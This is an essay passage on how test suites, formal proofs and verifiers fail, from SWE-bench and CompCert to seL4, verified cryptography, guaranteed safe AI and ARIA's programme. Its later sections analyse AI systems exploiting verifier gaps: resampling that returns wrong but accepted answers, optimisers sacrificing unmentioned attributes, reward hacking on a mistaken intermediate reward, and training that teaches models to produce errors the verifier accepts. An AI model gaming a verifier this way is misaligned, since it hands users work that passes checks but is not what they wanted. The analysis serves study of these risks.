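| Tests | Wanted patches | False acceptances | False rejections | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
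| No errors | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Too weak | 40 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Too strong | 40 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Both | 40 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

In the last row the score is exactly right, but half of the 40 accepted patches are unwanted, and the tests rejected 20 good ones. A researcher comparing models may not mind, provided the errors affect every model equally, but the tests are very little help in deciding whether to merge a particular patch.

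Fixing only one kind of error can also make the score less accurate. In the fourth row, if the benchmark's designers fixed every test that was too strong, the reported score would rise from 60 to 70, further from the true 40.

On SWE-bench Verified, the two errors may be of similar size. The stronger tests by Yu and colleagues lowered the leading agent's score by 16.6 points. The 82 flawed problems in OpenAI's audit could lower a model's score by up to 16.4 points, if the model solved all of them correctly and the tests rejected every solution. The loss must be smaller for a model like GPT-5.2, which passed some of these tests.

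METR's single false rejection in 27 issues looks surprisingly low next to OpenAI's 82 flawed problems. The small, non-random sample may partly explain this, but the standards also differ. OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests would reject a patch that works, while METR's maintainers asked whether they would merge it. Rejecting a patch that works but is badly written is therefore an error only by OpenAI's standard.

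### What the specification could have said

Many of the functional failures were avoidable. Running all of a project's existing tests takes only computing time and catches some patches that break other code, and harder tests catch more.

Some standards that maintainers apply in review can be turned into tests. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pydantic, a library for checking data. A contributor had added a way to leave out certain fields when saving data, and it worked. But it changed a format that other people's programs relied on, so a reviewer suggested adding an optional parameter instead. One test can check that the fields are missing from the output, and another can check that programs written for the old format still work.

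He and colleagues collected such demands from real reviews, built 303 repair tasks around them in 75 projects, and wrote separate tests for the repair and for the reviewer's demand. Four models produced 644 patches that passed the repair tests, but 221 of those (34.3%) failed the tests for the reviewer's demand, even though the task description had stated it. The 34.3% isn't a rate for ordinary patches either, because the researchers kept only tasks where a natural repair could work and still violate the demand.

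The models' working patches met the demand more often when the researchers stated it. The share that met it rose from 54.6% to 70.5% for GPT-5.5 and from 50.7% to 64.2% for GPT-5.4-mini. However, the share of tasks on which GPT-5.4-mini produced a working patch fell from 71.6% to 61.7%. Each model had only one attempt per task in each condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance. A verifier that ran both kinds of test would have rejected all 221 bad patches, however the model interpreted its instructions.

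He and colleagues deliberately limited the method by discarding review comments about formatting, naming and documentation, as well as requests too vague to turn into a test. Automatic tools can easily check formatting, but it is much harder to write a check for whether code is needlessly complicated or will be awkward to change later.

One FrontierCode task is to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` that prints every warning in a project to the standard error stream, and to make all existing warnings use it. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the new function and wrote the rest directly to the stream. The output is identical to that of a version that sends every line through `LOG_WARNING`, so no test of the output can distinguish the two. But if a maintainer later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, the first line of a warning will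 go to the new place and the remaining lines to the old one. The maintainers therefore made this a blocker.

They could state this rule once they had thought of it, and a program could probably enforce it. For criteria like readability, FrontierCode uses an LLM to grade the patch, so acceptance no longer guarantees what it would with a sound verifier. Even the criteria that a program can check took a lot of work to find, and each maintainer spent more than 40 hours on a task. That may be reasonable for a benchmark that many models will attempt, but a maintainer who wants one small bug fixed could write the patch in much less time.

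## Formally verified software in use, and plans to extend it to AI systems

A proof covers every input, so it avoids the main weakness of a test suite. Formally verified programs come with machine-checked proofs that they meet their specifications. Engineers have used such programs for well over a decade and have still found defects in them. Where those defects occurred gives some idea of whether the verifier, the world assumptions K, or the statement of what the user wanted goes wrong most often in practice.

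### CompCert: random tests of a verified compiler

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions for a processor. A bug in the compiler can turn a correct program into an incorrect one. CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, comes with a proof that if it finishes compiling a program, and the program never does anything that the C standard leaves undefined, then the compiled version has the same observable behaviour as the original. The standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as adding 1 to the largest value a signed integer type can hold.

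In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert alongside other compilers. They wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs free of undefined behaviour. Each program ends by printing a number calculated from the final values of its variables. The researchers compiled every program with several compilers and compared the printed numbers. If two differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake.

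"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to reports of more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert also had errors at first. One test checked whether −1 is less than or equal to an expression that can only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the program CompCert produced evaluated it as false. The researchers found six errors of this kind, all in the front end, the part of CompCert that reads the C program. The proof didn't cover that part.

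Two other bugs involved PowerPC processors. CompCert produced an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, but that instruction has only 16 bits for the number, so it can reserve at most 32,768 bytes. The formal description of the processor left out this limit, so the proof allowed the instruction. CompCert's developers had assumed that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would catch numbers that were too large, and it did.

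Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's proved middle end, the part of a compiler that rearranges a program to make it faster, although the researchers spent about six years of processor time looking. It found 49 bugs in GCC's middle end and 75 in LLVM's. In response to the bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to some of the C rules that had caused bugs in the front end.

John Regehr, one of the researchers, later ran more tests, and in these tests the unverified compilers did almost as well as CompCert. He ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1 and found no errors in CompCert. The first million exposed only one error in GCC, and the second million exposed none in GCC or in Clang, LLVM's C compiler. The developers of both had fixed most of the bugs that Csmith had found earlier.

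However, a compiler that correctly compiles a million randomly generated programs could still fail on about three in a million, and real programs differ from random ones. The proof also covers programs that Csmith can't generate, including those that use recursion or floating-point numbers.

### seL4 and its list of assumptions

seL4 is a microkernel, a small program at the centre of an operating system that controls access to memory and keeps other programs from interfering with one another. Its developers first proved that the C code meets its specification. On some processors the proofs now extend to the binary code that the machine runs, so users of those versions don't have to trust the compiler. The seL4 developers claim the highest level of assurance of any operating-system kernel.

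They also publish the conditions attached to that claim. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these among others:

- About 340 lines of handwritten assembly code are correct (the figure is for ARM processors).
- The roughly 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel leave it in the right initial state.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- No device that can write directly to memory overwrites the kernel.

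The last assumption matters to anyone who builds a product on seL4. Network cards and disks often bypass the processor's protections when they write to memory, so a faulty driver could damage the kernel. Developers have to verify those drivers as well or do without such devices.

The proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can travel. This assumption is known to be false because the model leaves out timing, and a program can sometimes learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes. The developers openly acknowledge this and point out that the proof is still valid for the channels in the model, but that isn't enough for a customer who wants secrets to stay secret.

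A short list of assumptions is useful in itself, because reviewers can focus on a few small pieces instead of thousands of lines of code. The developers advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions first, since these are much more likely to cause problems.

seL4 has also done well against attackers. As Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan from May 2026, the American defence research agency DARPA put seL4 and other verified components into real systems, including a manned helicopter, and they held up under sustained attack by hired testers. That is evidence about K as well as the proof, since the attackers were free to violate any assumption they could.

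### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

CompCert and seL4 each run on a single computer. A distributed system runs on several, which typically keep copies of the same data so that the service keeps running if one crashes. The computers keep the copies consistent by following a set of rules called a protocol, and these protocols are notoriously hard to implement.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified research prototypes, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16:

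| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allows a server to carry out one request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reports success after the prover has crashed |
| Shim layer | 11 | Chapar's servers apply an update again if the network delivers it twice |
| Protocol code | 0 | |

The shim layer is the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Its 11 bugs came from mismatches between the proofs' assumptions and how networks, disks and memory behave, so they were failures of K. For example, Verdi regularly saved a snapshot of its data, but it emptied the old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so the data was lost if the server crashed in between.

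One of the 11 is harder to classify because the code that failed had been verified. When a Verdi server recovers from a crash, the leading server collects the requests that the recovering server missed. The function that does this calls itself once for every missed request. If the recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the leader ran out of memory for nested calls and crashed. The recovering server could then crash each new leader in the same way until the whole service stopped. The proof was still valid because it made no claim about memory.

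Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. Verdi and Chapar had proofs of safety, meaning that the servers never do certain wrong things, but not of liveness, meaning that they eventually respond. A server that has stopped altogether still satisfies safety because it gives no wrong answers. Users run several copies of a server to keep the service going, so a specification that covers only safety omits much of the system's purpose.

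IronFleet's specification had a subtler gap. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and IronFleet's servers ignored the repeats, but the specification did not require them to. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. A single request to add 1 to a counter could then have added 2. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and that their definition of consistency did not include such a requirement, and they added a comment to the code to say so. The two groups disagreed only about whether the specification should have required servers to ignore repeats.

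The errors in the verification tools could have been the most damaging. IronFleet came with a 64-bit prover but 32-bit libraries, and the mismatch made the prover crash. The build tool read the first part of the output, which listed no errors, and stopped before the line reporting the crash. As a result, it would accept any program, including one that asserted that false is true. The fault was outside the part of the tool that reasons about proofs, so a perfect proof checker would not have prevented it.

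Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocol code, despite searching for them specifically. They also examined a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs. Of the 555 bugs reported, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users, but they offer a plausible reason for the difference. A verified component can fail in a way its specification forbids only if the programmer makes a mistake and a matching flaw in the specification or the verifier hides it. The shim layer is not checked this way, so a programmer's mistake alone can cause a failure there.

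These 16 bugs suggest that false assumptions are a more common problem than invalid proofs, at least in research prototypes. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its shim layer. The bugs alone aren't enough to estimate P(W), the chance that K is false when someone uses the system, because that also depends on how often servers crash at the wrong moment or networks repeat messages.

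### The attack on Wi-Fi

Also in 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published an attack on WPA2, the standard that then protected most Wi-Fi networks. Twelve years earlier, Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford had proved the security of its handshake, the four-message exchange in which a device and an access point agree on a new encryption key.

After the third message, the device installs the key and starts numbering the packets it sends. It combines the key with each packet's number to produce a stream of random-looking bits, k, and uses that stream to encrypt the packet. The encryption is secure only if the device never uses the same number twice with the same key.

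If the access point doesn't receive the fourth message, it sends the third again. The device then installs the same key a second time and starts numbering from the beginning. An attacker can make this happen by blocking the fourth message. Two different packets, p and q, may then have the same number and the same k, and combining their encrypted versions bit by bit cancels it:

*(p ⊕ k) ⊕ (q ⊕ k) = p ⊕ q*

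Here ⊕ gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. An attacker who can guess p, perhaps because it is a standard message, can work out q.

The proof showed that outsiders can't learn the key and that the device and access point can confirm each other's identity. Both claims remained true during the attack. But the proof's model left out the step where a device installs the key, so it could not rule out installing the key twice. Wi-Fi users want their messages to stay private, and keeping the key secret was not enough to ensure that. A specification that covered the packets might have exposed the problem.

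### Defects in verified cryptography, 2025 and 2026

Verified cryptography has since spread into products that millions of people use. Firefox and Linux contain code from HACL*, a cryptographic library. Its developers wrote about 245,000 lines in F*, a language for writing programs with proofs, and generated about 135,000 lines of C and assembly code from them. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Karthikeyan Bhargavan, 2026) describes the library's record over nine years. Twice, the developers found errors in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. More often, users found bugs in about 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany the generated code, typically when they ran the library on a kind of computer the developers had not tested.

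Bhargavan now works at Cryspen, which develops a newer library called libcrux. Symbolic Software (2026), a company that audits cryptographic code, described in a critical post how libcrux had silently produced wrong results on certain computers in late 2025. According to Bhargavan, the error was in code he had written himself to substitute for a special processor instruction. The proofs did not cover this code, and the machines he tested on never ran it.

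On 12 February 2026 he wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of libcrux. Symbolic Software (2026) responded the same day by reporting three bugs. Two were in the formal specification of ML-KEM, a key-exchange method meant to resist quantum computers, and the third was in a correctness proof.

Nadim Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, later brought the company's findings together. By June his preprint listed 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs:

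- Nine were in unverified code. One of these, a disagreement between versions of the code about the order of bytes, caused real decryption failures in a component of the messaging app Signal. Another could lead the software to use the same packet number twice, the mistake behind the Wi-Fi attack.
- Four were in code that the developers presented as formally verified. The ML-KEM specification had a wrong constant and left out a step of the calculation, and a proof about how the library stores data was false. In ML-DSA, a method for digital signatures, the specification of multiplication was wrong, and some proofs took it as an axiom.

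The second group contradicts the claim that the verified part had been free of defects. But a program may still compute the right thing when its specification contains a wrong constant. Cryspen also runs its code on standard test cases. If the code passes them while the specification gives different answers, no valid proof can show that the code meets the specification, so the proof must be missing, mistaken or based on a false axiom. The user may still get correct results, but more because of testing and careful programming than because of the proof.

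Such findings could help the reputation of Kobeissi's company and hurt Cryspen's. Despite the tone of their exchange, both sides agree that most of the bugs were outside the verified code. Kobeissi's main complaint is that users can't tell what the proofs cover, and Bhargavan wrote that Cryspen had begun revising its documentation to state its guarantees more precisely. Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in verified code from Amazon Web Services, but he thought Amazon had managed them better by documenting what the proofs cover and rerunning the proofs whenever the code changed.

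The dispute also extends to Cryspen's tools. To verify a program written in Rust, Cryspen translates it into F* with Hax. The proof is about the translation, so if Hax translates a line wrongly, the proof may not apply to the program people run. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) argues that Hax has structural gaps, and Bhargavan had already listed Hax among the things users have to trust. Lean's kernel bug of July 2026 was a more direct failure, because the proof checker itself accepted a false proof.

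### Using AI to verify software at scale

Until recently, writing proofs cost too much for most software to be formally verified. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) noted considerable disagreement about whether formal verification is practical beyond a few expensive, life-critical projects.

Experts can take years to verify a program by hand, but AI systems that write proofs may make this faster. Cade Metz of the New York Times reported in late 2026 that several start-ups, including &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, hope to verify the world's software with AI and Lean, and that Anthropic and OpenAI are working on it too. The start-ups want to verify programs in hours or days, partly because AI systems have become so good at finding and exploiting bugs. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor and co-founder of &Truth, argues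 that the methods behind the recent proofs of famous conjectures will also work for software.

Unlike a conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis, most software doesn't come with a statement that experts have studied for decades. Metz points out that somebody has to write a formal specification before an AI system can prove anything, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

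Making proofs easier to write could still remove many of the bugs described above. Developers at first left CompCert's front end and Verdi's shim layer unverified because proofs take work, and an AI system could extend the proofs to cover both. Fonseca and colleagues thought that verified code for network communication alone would have prevented about half of the shim-layer bugs. Each extension replaces an assumption about software with a theorem, until the remaining assumptions are about hardware and the outside world.

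The specification grows because it now has to describe networks and disks as well as the protocol. Ammann expects that as proofs become plentiful, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and that people will need to audit these especially carefully.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to go further and certify what AI systems do in the world. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A guaranteed safe AI system has three components besides the AI itself:

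- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which provides a guarantee that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee has to be quantitative. It can be a proof that a harmful event never happens in the model, or a reliable upper limit on its probability.

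Suppose an AI system controls a reservoir that holds 100 units of water. Every hour, the controller either adds 5 units or removes 6. According to the world model, rain adds no more than 4 units an hour. The safety specification is that the reservoir must never overflow.

Suppose the verifier establishes that the controller always fills the reservoir when the level is below 90 and always drains it otherwise. Then a level of 99 or less at the start of an hour leads to a level of 99 or less at the end:

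- Below 90, the level can rise by at most 5 + 4 = 9 units, so it stays below 99.
- From 90 to 99, the level falls by at least 6 − 4 = 2 units.

The same argument applies every hour, so the reservoir never overflows if it starts at 99 or less. Engineers call the condition "the level is at most 99" a barrier, because the system can't cross it. Ammann lists such barriers among the certificates that ARIA, the British agency funding her programme, hopes AI systems will learn to find. A barrier can be hard to find but is easy to check, so nobody needs to trust the AI system that found it.

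Every step of the proof used 4 units for the rain. If a storm adds 12 units in an hour when the level is 89 and the controller is filling, the level reaches 106 and the reservoir overflows. The proof is still correct, because the controller meets its specification within the model.

CompCert's proof also depends on a model, its formal description of a processor. But manufacturers design processors to follow a manual and make millions that behave almost identically, so an error in the description is likely to show up somewhere. Fixing the PowerPC bug meant adding one missing limit. The same description also serves for every program that anyone compiles. By contrast, no manual specifies how rain behaves, and a model of one valley may be useless in the next. For an AI system that advises patients or manages a company, the world model would have to describe how people respond to what the system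 tells them. K, which covers mostly machines for the compiler, would have to cover whatever part of the world the AI system can affect.

P(W) therefore dominates the bound on failure. If a certificate limits accidents in the model to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, the bound on failure is still about 1%.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They write that the model doesn't have to be complete, and that the necessary detail depends on the specification and on how people will use the system. But they say it should cover all future effects relevant to safety and, where feasible, overestimate them. If the reservoir model allows for 12 units of rain an hour, the guarantee will still hold during the storm.

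But a more cautious model makes the specification harder to meet. With 12 units of rain an hour and a drain that removes only 6, the level rises by 6 units an hour even when the controller does everything right. If the model lets such rain continue indefinitely, the verifier must reject every controller. If the model rules out too much, though, the next storm can break the guarantee. The definition permits designers to use several models and give each a probability, but this doesn't help with a possibility that none of the models includes.

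### The objection from the physical world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson questions whether anyone can build good enough world models for the dangers that people worry about most. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which a prover could derive what will happen. Even if they did, a prover would need accurate data about the initial conditions, which are very difficult to obtain. Dickson adds that engineers have known about such limits for decades, and he finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed them.

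One part of the objection is stronger than the other. In the reservoir example, the starting water level is easy to measure, and the rules are simple except for the weather. For a system that could help somebody design a dangerous virus, the model would have to predict what an unfamiliar molecule does in a human body. It is hard to see how it could overestimate that effect without treating almost every molecule as deadly.

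Steve Omohundro, who has argued for provably safe systems alongside the physicist Max Tegmark, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agreed that the transition from current technology would be very difficult, but he expected AI systems to become much better at mathematics over the next decade and people to face much more powerful adversaries, so verification would become more feasible and more necessary. He also argued that engineers should design systems whose safety they can formally verify, which is a different task from analysing existing systems.

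Omohundro's prediction about mathematics has held up well, as the proofs of 2026 show. But proving theorems faster doesn't make a system better at predicting rainfall, so this part of the reply addresses Dickson's objection only indirectly. An AI system might also help build better models, but those would still need to be tested against observations.

The argument about design is stronger. The reservoir's owners could install a drain that removes 12 units an hour. A controller that fills the reservoir only when the level is below 83 would then pass even with the cautious model, because 83 + 5 + 12 = 100 and the level can't rise while the drain is open. This design requires a larger drain and leaves less water stored. The approach works when engineers control the relevant part of the world, such as when they can replace a drain or separate two computers. They can't redesign the human immune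 system or the people who read a chatbot's output.

Another partial answer in Ammann's plan is to monitor the system while it runs. If a rain gauge records 8 units in an hour, the model is wrong, and a simpler backup controller can stop filling the reservoir and open the drain. This helps if the monitor measures the right thing and leaves enough time to act. Both are often possible with aircraft and power grids, but a single harmful message from a chatbot does its damage once somebody reads it.

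Some critics object more to the claims made for formal verification than to the method itself. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) told AI safety researchers that he liked formal verification and wanted it in a portfolio of approaches, but that many papers "substantially over-claim". His criticism resembles James Fetzer's 1988 complaint about program proofs. CompCert and seL4 suggest that a proof can be very valuable when its developers state their assumptions plainly and other people challenge those assumptions. They offer little evidence about certificates whose main assumption is a model of society.

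### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to apply these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with Dalrymple as its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", which would check its outputs against a world model and a safety specification.

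In November 2025, Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* why he had cancelled the programme's competition to fund a team to train specialised AI models. General models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to the programme's other main project, an open-source set of tools that AI agents and people can use to write models, specifications and proofs.

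ARIA also cancelled a second round of funding for applications to physical systems such as energy grids, though existing projects continued. To build a world model of pharmaceutical supply chains for one of these projects, a team from the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and created a library of mathematical models of how the chains work.

Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published the new plan in May 2026, describing timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before. The aim is now to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. By December, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency was backing eight projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. The projects include work on containing AI agents and protecting code in millions of Android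 devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA cited the pace of AI progress, the urgency of defending computer systems and the faster feedback in information technology as reasons for the change, but not Dickson's objection. Still, his objection applies much less strongly to the new projects, because the world model for security software consists largely of other software, networks and processors, which people built to follow written rules. The programme has postponed most of the experiments that would have tested whether anyone can give a useful guarantee for an AI system acting in the wider world, so that question remains as open as it was in 2024.

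ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explained in June that the funding call for the security projects had two tracks, one for teams to build and verify critical components and another for teams to attack them. The second track addresses what the proofs don't cover, because an attacker looks for a case that the specification allows but its writers didn't want, or for an assumption that someone can make false.

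## What happens when a system searches for whatever the verifier accepts

ARIA's attack teams deliberately look for gaps in a specification. A system that generates candidates until one passes can find the same gaps without anyone intending it, because a candidate that passes only because of a gap still counts as a success.

### Choosing among candidates

Suppose a share p of the candidates is useful. The verifier accepts all of these, but it also accepts a share a of the others. The useful share of the accepted solutions is then:

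*p / (p + (1 − p)a)*

If a = 0.05 and 10% of the candidates are useful, the formula gives 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.045), or about 69%. If only 1% are useful, it gives 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495), or about 17%. The verifier is equally strict in both cases, but on the harder task most of what it accepts is unwanted. To get back to 69%, it would have to pass about 1 in 220 unwanted candidates instead of 1 in 20.

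The earlier example with 100,000 candidates used the same arithmetic for a verifier that makes mistakes about S. Here a includes every accepted solution that the user doesn't want, so it can be above zero even for a sound verifier if S is too weak. If the verifier also rejects some useful candidates, the useful share is even lower.

Drawing more candidates doesn't change this share. With p = 0.01, a batch of 100 candidates contains on average one useful solution and about five unwanted ones that pass, and the system can't tell them apart. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that if the system picks at random among the accepted candidates, its chance of returning a useful one is the useful share multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all. For p = 0.01 and a = 0.05, this gives:

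| Candidates | Returns nothing | Returns a useful solution | Returns an unwanted solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 54% | 8% | 38% |
| 50 | 5% | 16% | 79% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 17% | 83% |

There is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 candidates is useful, but the system returns a useful one only 17% of the time. The extra computing mostly causes the system to return a wrong answer where it would otherwise have returned none.

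### Resampling against weak tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling on two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They had models of different strengths write at least 200 programs per HumanEval exercise and at least 50 per MBPP exercise. Each exercise comes with a few tests, and they ran the programs that passed these through extended versions with many more tests, which other researchers had published.

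Weaker models had a higher share of wrong programs among those that passed. For some models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt. Such a model can't match that rate by trying again, even with unlimited computing power.

The researchers also found that answers that passed on later attempts were less trustworthy than those that passed early. The formula describes a single task, for which the number of attempts makes no difference, but a real collection mixes easy and hard tasks. The model solves the easy ones within a few attempts, so an answer that passes only on the tenth probably belongs to a hard task, where p is low.

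In the model that Stroebl and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of the tasks are easy. Llama writes a correct program 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones, and the tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. A program accepted on the first attempt is therefore correct 84% of the time. This falls to 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third, then approaches 37%. With a single attempt, the user gets a correct program for 56% of tasks and a wrong one for 11%. With unlimited attempts, these rise to 72% and 28%, so trying again adds slightly more wrong programs than correct ones.

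How many attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. In this model, if the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts is two. If the harm is twice the benefit, the best number is one, and if it is ten times the benefit, the system isn't worth using at all. In experiments with actual samples from four Llama and Code Llama models, the best number was never more than five when the harm was four times the benefit. When the harm was lower, the best number was much higher for some models, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

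Current models solve such exercises far more reliably, and with p = 0.9, even these weak tests would give a useful share of 97%. But people give better models harder tasks, which lowers p again.

Better models can also raise *a*. On three coding benchmarks, Iyengar found that tests were more likely to accept a wrong program if a stronger model had written it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a more extreme case, in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's. This means *a* rose from 0.32 to 0.83. If *p* had also doubled from 0.3 to 0.6, the useful share would have risen from 57% to only 64%, compared with 82% if *a* had stayed the same.

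Adding more verifiers doesn't necessarily help either, because they may miss the same errors. Iyengar had eight LLM judges examine answers to competition mathematics problems, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. A majority vote lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. For example, if a single judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, while the majority accepts 90% and 50%, that share falls. Iyengar found this effect on the mathematics problems but not on graduate-level science questions.

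### Optimising what the specification mentions

Resampling draws candidates from a fixed source. An optimiser changes the candidates to raise their scores, so it can find solutions that the source would almost never produce.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed what happens when the score leaves out something the user values. In their model, the world has several attributes, and the user is better off whenever any of them rises. The user gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of the attributes. The machine then moves the world step by step towards the highest score it can reach. The result depends on these assumptions:

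- Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls.
- The objective omits at least one attribute that the user cares about.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for the user.
- The omitted attribute can fall very low.

Under these conditions, full optimisation leaves the user worse off than at the start. The theorem also shows that, for any level of wellbeing, however low, the machine will take the user to that level or below if the floor for the omitted attribute is low enough. This holds whichever attributes are mentioned and whichever route the machine takes. It happens because the machine can still convert any amount of the omitted attribute above its floor into a higher score.

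Suppose a company wants a program that runs fast and that its staff can easily change, so it scores programs on speed and clarity. When either score is 0, the company loses 4 hours a month to the corresponding problem, slow running or confusing code. Each extra point halves that loss. The two scores can add up to at most 4, and the specification mentions only speed.

| Speed | Clarity | Hours lost to waiting | Hours lost to unclear code | Total |
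|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 6 | −2 | 0.06 | 16 | 16.06 |
| 8 | −4 | 0.02 | 64 | 64.02 |

Optimising speed at first cuts the company's losses by more than half. By the third row the benefit has gone, although the speed score has improved at every step. The company ends up no worse off than when it began if clarity can't drop below 0, but loses 64 hours a month if clarity can drop to −4.

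The assumptions don't always hold. Two attributes can rise together if the system gets better at the task as a whole, because that relaxes the limit on resources. In the maintainers' reviews of AI-written patches, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on earlier models in code quality, which the benchmark's tests didn't measure.

The machine in the theorem also never stops optimising, whereas most verifiers only accept or reject, so a system can stop as soon as it passes. If the specification requires a speed of at least 2, a system that stops there ends at the best row of the table. But if it requires at least 6, the company loses 16 hours. A pass mark therefore protects the omitted attributes only if the system can reach it without sacrificing them.

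Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe other ways to avoid this problem. The user can give the machine a complete objective, or stop it from changing anything the objective doesn't mention, though that restriction is hard to enforce when nobody has a list of those things. The user can also revise the objective at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most. In the example, the company would ask for speed at the start and stop at the second row. Revising the objective works if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the user to react.

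An objective that omits nothing can also go wrong, because a small error in one reward can be enough to lose the whole benefit. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent receives a large reward M for reaching its real goal, then spends a long time in an ordinary state with no reward. The designer mistakenly adds a reward of M/20 for being at an intermediate stage on the way. The agent can collect M/20 at every step by staying there, so the best strategy under the mistaken rewards is never to go on to the goal.

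### Training against a verifier that makes mistakes

Many current models learn partly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to each question, and a verifier accepts or rejects each one. Training then raises the probability of the answers that scored above the group's average. Errors in the verifier therefore affect what the model learns as well as which answers the user sees.

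Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the effect of random errors. In their mathematical model, everything depends on the sign of one number:

*J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)*

If J is positive, right answers become slightly more common relative to wrong ones in every round, so the model ends up fully accurate however noisy the verifier is, though a smaller J makes this take longer. At J = 0 the model learns nothing, and if J is negative it gets worse. Rad and colleagues saw the same change from improvement to decline when they trained a small model on Python tasks and deliberately corrupted the rewards.

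This is much more encouraging than the result for resampling. A verifier that accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has J = 0.3, which is enough for learning because training can average out the errors over many rounds. But if a user needs one answer and half the candidates are right, selecting with the same verifier returns a wrong answer 36% of the time.

Training budgets are finite, though, and noise lowered the final score in these experiments. The model scored 20.8 with correct rewards. With J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that adjusting training for the verifier's two error rates can recover some of the loss.

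The more serious problem is that real verifiers don't err at random. A test suite that misses a bug will miss it every time, so the model earns a reward whenever it writes a program with that bug. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning down, but a model can learn to produce wrong answers that the verifier consistently accepts.

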